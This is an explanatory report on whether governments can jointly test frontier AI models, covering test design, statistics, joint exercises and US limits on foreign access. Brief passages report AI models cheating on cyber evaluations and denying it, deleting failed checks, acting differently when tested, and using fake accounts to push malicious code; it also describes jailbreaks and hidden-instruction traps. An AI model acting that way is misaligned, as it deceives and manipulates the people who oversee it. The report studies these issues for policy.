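# Can states agree to test frontier AI models together? Proposals, obstacles and arms-control precedents

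## What an agreement on shared testing would cover

Shared testing means that two or more governments test frontier AI models together, or test them separately but in the same way. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them all over the world. Governments worry that these models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and that they might come to act without human control. Several governments have set up institutes to test for these abilities, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

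A dangerous model built in one country can do harm in another, which gives even rivals a reason to cooperate on testing. It is less clear what they would be agreeing to, because testing can mean anything from putting a few hundred questions to a public chatbot to taking a copy of the model to a government laboratory. A government might well let a rival ask the questions but would almost certainly refuse to let it take a copy.

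### How a test produces a score

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, here mostly in dangerous areas. In July 2026 UK AISI published one that compared closed models with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking exercises, and stopped an attempt once the model had used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The reported score was the average success rate.

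*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, in order, the choices involved in designing a test. It is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The tester first writes down what ability the test should measure and why, because testing knowledge of a security textbook requires different tasks from testing the ability to break into a company. The tester then chooses the tasks, avoiding those that every good model already solves, which don't show which model is stronger, and those that have leaked into a model's training data, which inflate its score. Testers guard against leaks with held-out tests, whose questions they keep secret. This precaution is a problem when two governments test together, because a government that shares its questions can't be sure that the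 other side's companies won't train on them.

Next the tester sets the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use and the scoring method. A hacking exercise usually has a built-in check, such as a hidden string of text that the model must find. Longer written answers need a judge, often another AI model that applies a marking scheme. Under the guide, testers should compare a sample of the judge's marks with human ones. After a small trial, the tester runs the full test and keeps a complete log of it.

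Someone then has to read the test logs, because models can cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models UK AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The International Network's guide lists common ways of cheating: looking up answers online, deleting a check that the model's work has failed, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. It also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A percentage score from a foreign laboratory is therefore weak evidence without the logs behind it.

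### Why elicitation changes the result

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Extra computing alone can change a result substantially. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI ran models on hacking tasks at several token limits and estimated the longest task a model could finish four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

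The gain from a larger budget seems fairly regular in this field. UK AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, though it cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely. On a test of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

Two governments could run the same exercises on the same model, each following its own procedures, and reach estimates of its abilities that differ several-fold. An agreement to use the same test would therefore have to specify the budget, tools and prompts as well as the questions. It would also have to name the version of the model, because abilities can change between versions. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved the simulated network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts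 and a second network, which no model had previously beaten, in 3 of 10.

Errors in elicitation mostly make a model look weaker than it is, so a state that wanted a reassuring score for its own industry could get one by putting little effort into testing, and no one could tell from the score. UK AISI called in July 2025 for common tools and shared norms on elicitation. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

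### How many tasks a verdict needs

Suppose two governments agree that any model scoring 65% or more on a set of hacking tasks needs extra safeguards before release. A model solves 60 of 100. It looks safely under the limit, but the 100 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the testers might have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the size of that error, where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks:

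standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval, the range that should contain the true rate in 95 cases out of 100, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 50% to 70%. The limit of 65% lies inside that range, so this test can't show whether the model is above or below it. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the interval is 57–63%, which puts the model clearly under the limit. By the same arithmetic, about 370 tasks would be just enough to tell 60% from 65%.

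The formula slightly understates the uncertainty in small tests. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) found in simulations that a nominal 95% interval on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a score of 60 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 50% to 69%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

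Tasks that resemble one another add more uncertainty. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. If the 1,000 hacking tasks were variations on a few dozen networks, and the same ratio applied, their interval would widen to roughly 51–69% and the limit would again fall inside it. Repeating each task reduces the error from chance differences between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks.

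Cost also limits testing. One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 50 billion tokens, 200 times as many as 100 tasks at the 2.5 million limit. The most realistic tests therefore use few runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network UK AISI has built, in all 12 of its attempts. The simple formula gives a perfect score no margin of error, but the Wilson interval puts the true success rate anywhere from about 76% upwards. Even 76% is alarming, but 12 attempts are too few to show whether the model exceeds a treaty limit of 90%.

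Governments that agreed on a limit would also have to decide whether a model passes unless a test shows it is over the limit, or passes only if a test shows it is under.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn also depends on the level of access, meaning how much of the model the developer lets the tester use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts levels of access by how deep they reach into the model.

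A tester using the public product has the same access as any customer, so the developer doesn't need to cooperate or even know about the test. But the product's safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, which hides what the underlying model could do, and usage limits may prevent the tester from running enough attempts. This testing also happens after release, so any danger it uncovers is already in a product the public can use.

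Testers with access to an unreleased model, usually through an online connection to the developer's servers, can report a danger while the developer can still act on it. They are usually short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

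A model with its safeguards removed answers every request it can, so testing it shows roughly what a criminal could get by bypassing them. UK AISI ran its Zero Energy test this way, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are engaged. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The developer's risk is that a malicious tester could use the unguarded model in a real attack. Contracts and vetting may contain that risk between allies, but an American company seems unlikely to accept it from a Chinese state laboratory, or a Chinese company from an American one.

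Visible reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a task before it answers, helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do the task from one that declines or holds back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this reasoning can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answers do not show.

A tester who holds a model's weights can retrain it to draw out hidden abilities, examine its internal workings and run as many tests as the available computers allow, all without being observed. The tester also has the product itself, and can run or alter it at will. Developers can offer part of the benefit without handing over a copy, by letting testers retrain or inspect a model that stays on the company's own servers. Even then, Charnock and colleagues warn, a tester who sees the probabilities the model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and design. Secure enclaves,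 protected parts of a computer that run a program without letting the machine's operator see inside, might further narrow the gap between this kind of access and holding the weights. Governments don't need to negotiate access to open-weight models, because any government can already download them.

### Five degrees of agreement

Governments can cooperate on testing to very different degrees. The table lists five, showing what the governments do and what each government has to give up.

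| Degree of agreement | What the governments do | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Tell one another how they choose tasks, elicit and score | Some know-how |
| Running the same tests separately | Use one set of tasks and settings, each on the models it can reach | The secrecy of the test questions |
| Sharing results | Pass on scores and, ideally, the logs behind them | Knowledge of what its own companies' models can do |
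| Testing one another's models | Admit foreign testers to models built at home, at an agreed level of access | Control over who examines those models |
| Agreeing limits with checks | Fix a level of capability that requires safeguards or a halt, and verify that all keep to it | Freedom to build or release what it likes |

Verification, in the last row, means checking that another party is keeping to an agreement. Without it, each party has to take the other's word that it is observing a limit. States need not go through the degrees in order. Two governments can share results from quite different tests, and a government can test a rival's open-weight model without any agreement. But the arrangements tend to demand more of states further down the table, and the demands increase most where foreign testers gain access to a model its developer has kept closed.

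### The commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul

Governments first made joint commitments on AI testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. Computer Weekly's *28 governments and EU agree to safe AI development* reports that China was among the 28 countries that signed the general declaration on AI risks with the European Union. China did not join the separate statement on testing. The British government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, along with ten AI companies and company divisions. They planned to work towards shared methods and to share results where it was safe, but each government was to ensure that models developed in its own country were tested, working with others that had "aligned interests".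 Accounts differ on whether China attended the second day's talks. A news report carried by WTAQ said that its representatives were not included, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) says that vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended the leaders' closed meetings that day, without public acknowledgement at the time.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which raised the possibility of exchanging evaluations and data sets or creating them jointly. The signatories also declared an ambition to link their institutes in a network, which was formed in November 2024. The day after the signing, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, again without China, moved closer to setting limits. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement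 for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The statement contained no means of verification. Although the Chinese government was absent from both statements, a UK government press release listed firms from China among the 16 that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

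## The joint tests run by a network of government institutes

The network that governments had hoped for at Seoul was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members, each a government institute or office: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The ten planned to do research, build common testing practices, work towards shared ways of interpreting test results, and bring in more countries. Their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of domestic test results, "as appropriate", so the statement does not oblige any member to test a model or share its findings.

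At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the civil-society project CADE, described this as a shift away from institutional safety frameworks and towards comparable ways of measuring AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI, the American member, also takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes it unlikely to propose China for membership.

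The members have published three joint tests, all between November 2024 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later tests and had found none by October 2026. They also recorded what each institute did, as far as the published reports show.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
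|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran tests | Led language tests, ran all ten languages | Led fraud and data-leak tests, ran them |
| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran tests | Led hacking tests, ran them | Led hacking tests, ran them |
| United States | Co-led, ran tests | Commented on hacking analysis | Took no part |
| Japan | No role recorded | Co-led language tests, reran Japanese | Translated and graded Japanese |
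| Australia | No role recorded | Reran Mandarin | Ran hacking tests |
| France | No role recorded | Supplied a hacking test, graded French | Wrote tasks, ran variations |
| South Korea | No role recorded | Translated and graded Korean | Ran variations |
| European Union | No role recorded | Commented on hacking analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | No role recorded | Translated and graded Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and graded Farsi |
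| Kenya | No role recorded | Graded Kiswahili | Wrote fraud tasks, graded Kiswahili |

The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the scoring tools. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the three tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the last test, but Singapore ran them on its own software and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. Allies can probably manage without that, but rivals would find it harder, because a Chinese institute that sent its questions to London and got back a set of percentages would have to take them largely on trust.

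### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public tests because they were more interested in learning how to test together than in the scores. One was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives first results of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

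The institutes all used the same question set, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain a gap of 6.5 points. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. An answer is marked wrong if the program fails to extract a correct answer from the text, or if the model runs out of tokens before reaching one. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

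On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, the scores differed for another reason. The institutes reported an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model gives is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. None of them had made a mistake this time, but they had prompted the model differently. The Americans had asked it to reason step by step and had spent time refining their instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions, with four examples from Singapore and none from Britain. If the three governments had agreed on a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of scores across different ways of prompting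 than to treat one score as correct.

The United States also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to test properly in other languages, and several members could provide them.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

For the second exercise, which the members published at the Paris summit in February 2025, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, but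 does not identify which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly within 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, with at least one of them giving an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

A third model graded the same answers so the institutes could compare an AI judge with the human graders. The judge disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader failed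 it because it helped the user go ahead with the test.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's team translated its prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer worked as tests of malicious use. English names left in translated prompts were another problem because they mixed two languages. Each score also comes from a single run, although Singapore had found in English and Japanese that repeated runs gave similar results.

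Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in English and Korean. It also ran the model ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a test that France had built for internal use. Drawing on the pilot, the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them from having to reconcile results afterwards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes this strand but gives no success rates.

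### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a model that can plan and use tools, such as an email account or a file system, to carry out a task. The members tested agents in their third exercise and published the first results for a meeting in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

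In the strand on fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore tested a closed model and a smaller open-weight model on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Some were innocent but contained a trap, for example a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were vague enough that the agent could make a mistake, such as a request to email someone when the address book held two people with that name.

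The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, but they don't measure safety alone. An agent could also fail a task because it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The translators had to adapt code as well as prose because each language needed its own version of 132 tools. If they changed a name in a task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool could fail, which might lower the agent's score.

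Two further models served as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts their average disagreement with the human graders at about 23% and 28%, well above the rates for simple conversations. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human graders failed these agents for starting the task, but some judges passed them because they hadn't finished it. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, except in Mandarin. Errors of this size could reverse a verdict. If a judge differed from people on 23% of tasks, always leniently, it would report a 69% pass rate where people found 46%. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another about whether the same behaviour was harmful.

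In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began from a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. Seah and colleagues suggest that the second model was less sensitive because other settings already kept it from choosing unlikely words. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, apparently because of a labelling mix-up. The slip is small, but it could leave two governments relying on the same exercise with opposite advice about a model.

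Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and UK AISI's later experiments with larger limits proved them right. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

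### What the members agreed, and what they left open

At San Diego the members used this experience to agree on eight points, which they published in February 2026, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. The members agreed, among other things, that testers should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures. They also agreed that reports should treat each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

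No government would have to give up much to follow these rules. The members found it harder to settle what testers should share, since a full account of a method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also left open whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures would lead to harm, what to prioritize when time and money are short, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI product as opposed to the model inside it. They planned to use the India summit to compare lessons and agree on priorities for the next phase.

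The institutes published their first best-practice document, the guide to automated evaluation mentioned earlier, alongside a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Anyone drafting an agreement on testing would need its distinction between scoring, which should be the same for every model, and prompts, which can differ. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should fit the prompts to that model, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little from another. To stop this from inflating the score, NAAIMES recommends adjusting the prompts on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and reporting only the score on tasks that were set aside. The guide also warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, so two governments could get different scores with the same settings.

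The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, or studies of how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. It leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. These kinds of test bear most directly on weapons and cyberattack. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, although the members named this in 2024 as something to work on together.

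Individual institutes have published their own answers to some of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. The French institute advised testers with few resources to start with the decision a test is meant to inform. The network's members have not announced a common rule on exchanging sensitive test data. They plan to write about AI agents next.

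### Released models and mostly public tests

None of the three exercises involved an unreleased model, as far as the published reports show. The models named in the reports were all open-weight, and the reports mention no early access to the anonymous closed ones. Some members do test unreleased models, but through their own arrangements with developers. None of the joint exercises tested knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. The hacking tasks came from public sets, apart from the French one. The members warned against reading the second exercise as evidence that any model was unsafe or fit for release. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' account of the agent exercise, describes the main focus as "improving testing methods, not ranking models".

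The three institutes in the pilot had good reason to begin with a public model and a public maths test, because they could show one another everything. If they had started with an unreleased model and a secret test on biological weapons, security rules might well have kept them from exchanging transcripts, and without the transcripts they might never have found out why Singapore's score was too low. Laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons inspectors also have to prove themselves first, in proficiency tests. The institutes also improved from one exercise to the next. In the third, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them.

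The Network has published no joint test since July 2025. The models in that exercise did poorly on Cybench, and much stronger ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have appeared since. The United States, home to many of the companies with the most important models, had stopped taking part in the joint tests by the third round, though it remains a member and hosted the San Diego meeting.

Better methods also do little to address governments' reasons for holding back. No member had to give the others access to a company's secret model or accept a bad result for one of its own companies by name. France did let Britain run its internal hacking test, a small step towards sharing secret questions, but Britain is a close ally. The exercises were worth doing, and any later agreement would need their lessons. However, they offer little evidence that the members would go further together, and almost none about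 whether rivals would cooperate.

The pilot would nonetheless be easy for rivals to copy. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same open-weight model through the same public test, exchange their logs and trace the cause of any difference. Neither would have to reveal anything about its own companies' unreleased models, and they would mainly give away some know-how about prompting. They would learn whether their testers can get the same score. Three friendly governments at first failed to do so on a test of primary-school maths.

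## Which governments get to test American models before release

The International Network ran its joint exercises on models that were already public, as far as its reports show. A government that wants to test an unreleased American model has to arrange this with the developer, and in 2026 it has often needed the US government's consent as well. Britain seems to have had more access than any other foreign country, but even Britain has lost it at short notice.

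### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' new institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together and look into exchanging staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says they would "work seamlessly with each other".

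The memorandum was more cautious. Under it, the institutes intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A company that gives the American institute an unreleased model to test can forbid it by contract to share what it learns, in which case the British institute would have to ask the company directly. The memorandum also did not promise access to unreleased models.

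The institutes nevertheless got that access within the year. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Each institute ran its own tests on each model, and they published the results together after the release. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, including AI development, and also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards.

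The American institute tested each model on the 40 public hacking tasks in Cybench, which the International Network later used too. Sonnet solved 13 and o1 solved 18, while the best older model solved 14. That four-task lead is weak evidence that o1 was better. The result on safeguards was clearer, since the institutes could routinely get round Sonnet's. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. Even so, two governments had examined unreleased models together, with the companies' agreement.

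### What American companies give their own government

The US government's access has grown since then. According to MeriTalk, its institute first reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI, the institute's successor, has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

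Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of the government can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified facilities. One stated purpose is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". This gives the government a reason to keep results secret even from allies, because it gains little by telling other countries exactly how far ahead its companies are.

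On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on early access to AI models. He had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Under the final order, federal agencies design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing. Thirty days is about as long as the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations, and several times as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

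The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the framework's three steps. A small group of security officials builds a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models exceed a classified threshold. Participating developers are asked to hand over those models for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

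The federation objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish the criteria and that federally funded research centres check the standards, since these centres do not depend on the developers for money.

Secrecy also makes testing harder for allies. A foreign government can't run the same test unless Washington shares the questions, and it can't tell whether its result would count as dangerous unless Washington also shares the threshold. Britain might obtain both through its close intelligence ties with the United States, but a classified test is hard to turn into a common standard for ten countries, let alone for rivals.

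### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first one to a limited group of companies and institutions because it judged the model too risky to distribute widely. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the group, citing concerns about computing power and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

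On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. The table shows foreign governments' access over the following months. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Access | Who decided |
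|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | UK AISI | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Anthropic |
| 12 June | All foreign governments | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department |
| Early September | UK AISI | No early access to Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, while coordinating wider access with Washington |
| 10 September | ENISA | Testing Mythos 5, three months after its release | Anthropic, after talks with the EU |
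| Late September | UK AISI | New Anthropic and OpenAI models only after US tests | White House, by request |
| 11 October | UK AISI | Early access possible again, according to press reports | White House, leaving the choice to developers |

Helping to test Fable 5 did not protect Britain from US export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Fable 5 and one other model.

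Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order required a licence to send the models abroad or to let foreigners inside the United States use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that ENISA, which Anthropic had invited to join Glasswing, learned it would not get access. The EU then opened talks with the White House, because agreement with the company was no longer enough.

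An administration official gave Axios two reasons for the controls: another company had found a way round the safeguards, and the models had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic disputed the first, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

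Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and it was a poor reason to cut off allied governments. The official's second reason is harder to dismiss, because a government may want time to repair its systems before more people can use a powerful hacking tool, however well the tool's safeguards work.

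On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls by allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

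Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the export controls were lifted, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" on expanding access to them. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an export order. At the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). A company that wants to avoid another shutdown has good reason to ask Washington first, whatever the law requires.

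Anthropic also offered the US government more than it had before. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with technical staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised computing power for government tests and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic hoped this could become the start of a template for global coordination, but it made these commitments only to the US government.

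### Britain loses its early access for a month

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had excluded the institute from testing a frontier model before launch. Other companies were still giving the institute early access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also presents the decision as Anthropic's own.

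UK AISI had reported in July that Mythos 5 used fake accounts during one of the institute's evaluations to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic did not explain why it excluded the institute, but US policy is a better explanation than a wish to avoid a critical tester. The company had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and was again coordinating wider access with the US government.

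The policy became public on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these launches.

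A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also noted that the developers were American and called the request standard policy for new frontier models. That policy is hard to reconcile with 2024, when the two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, or with June 2026, when both governments tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The Americans may always have started a few days earlier. But if their review lasts until launch, British testers can't start until the public has the model.

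On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. American developers can again give Britain early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The decision does not require them to. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the reversal a big win for Britain and says its government was preparing to call for international regulation.

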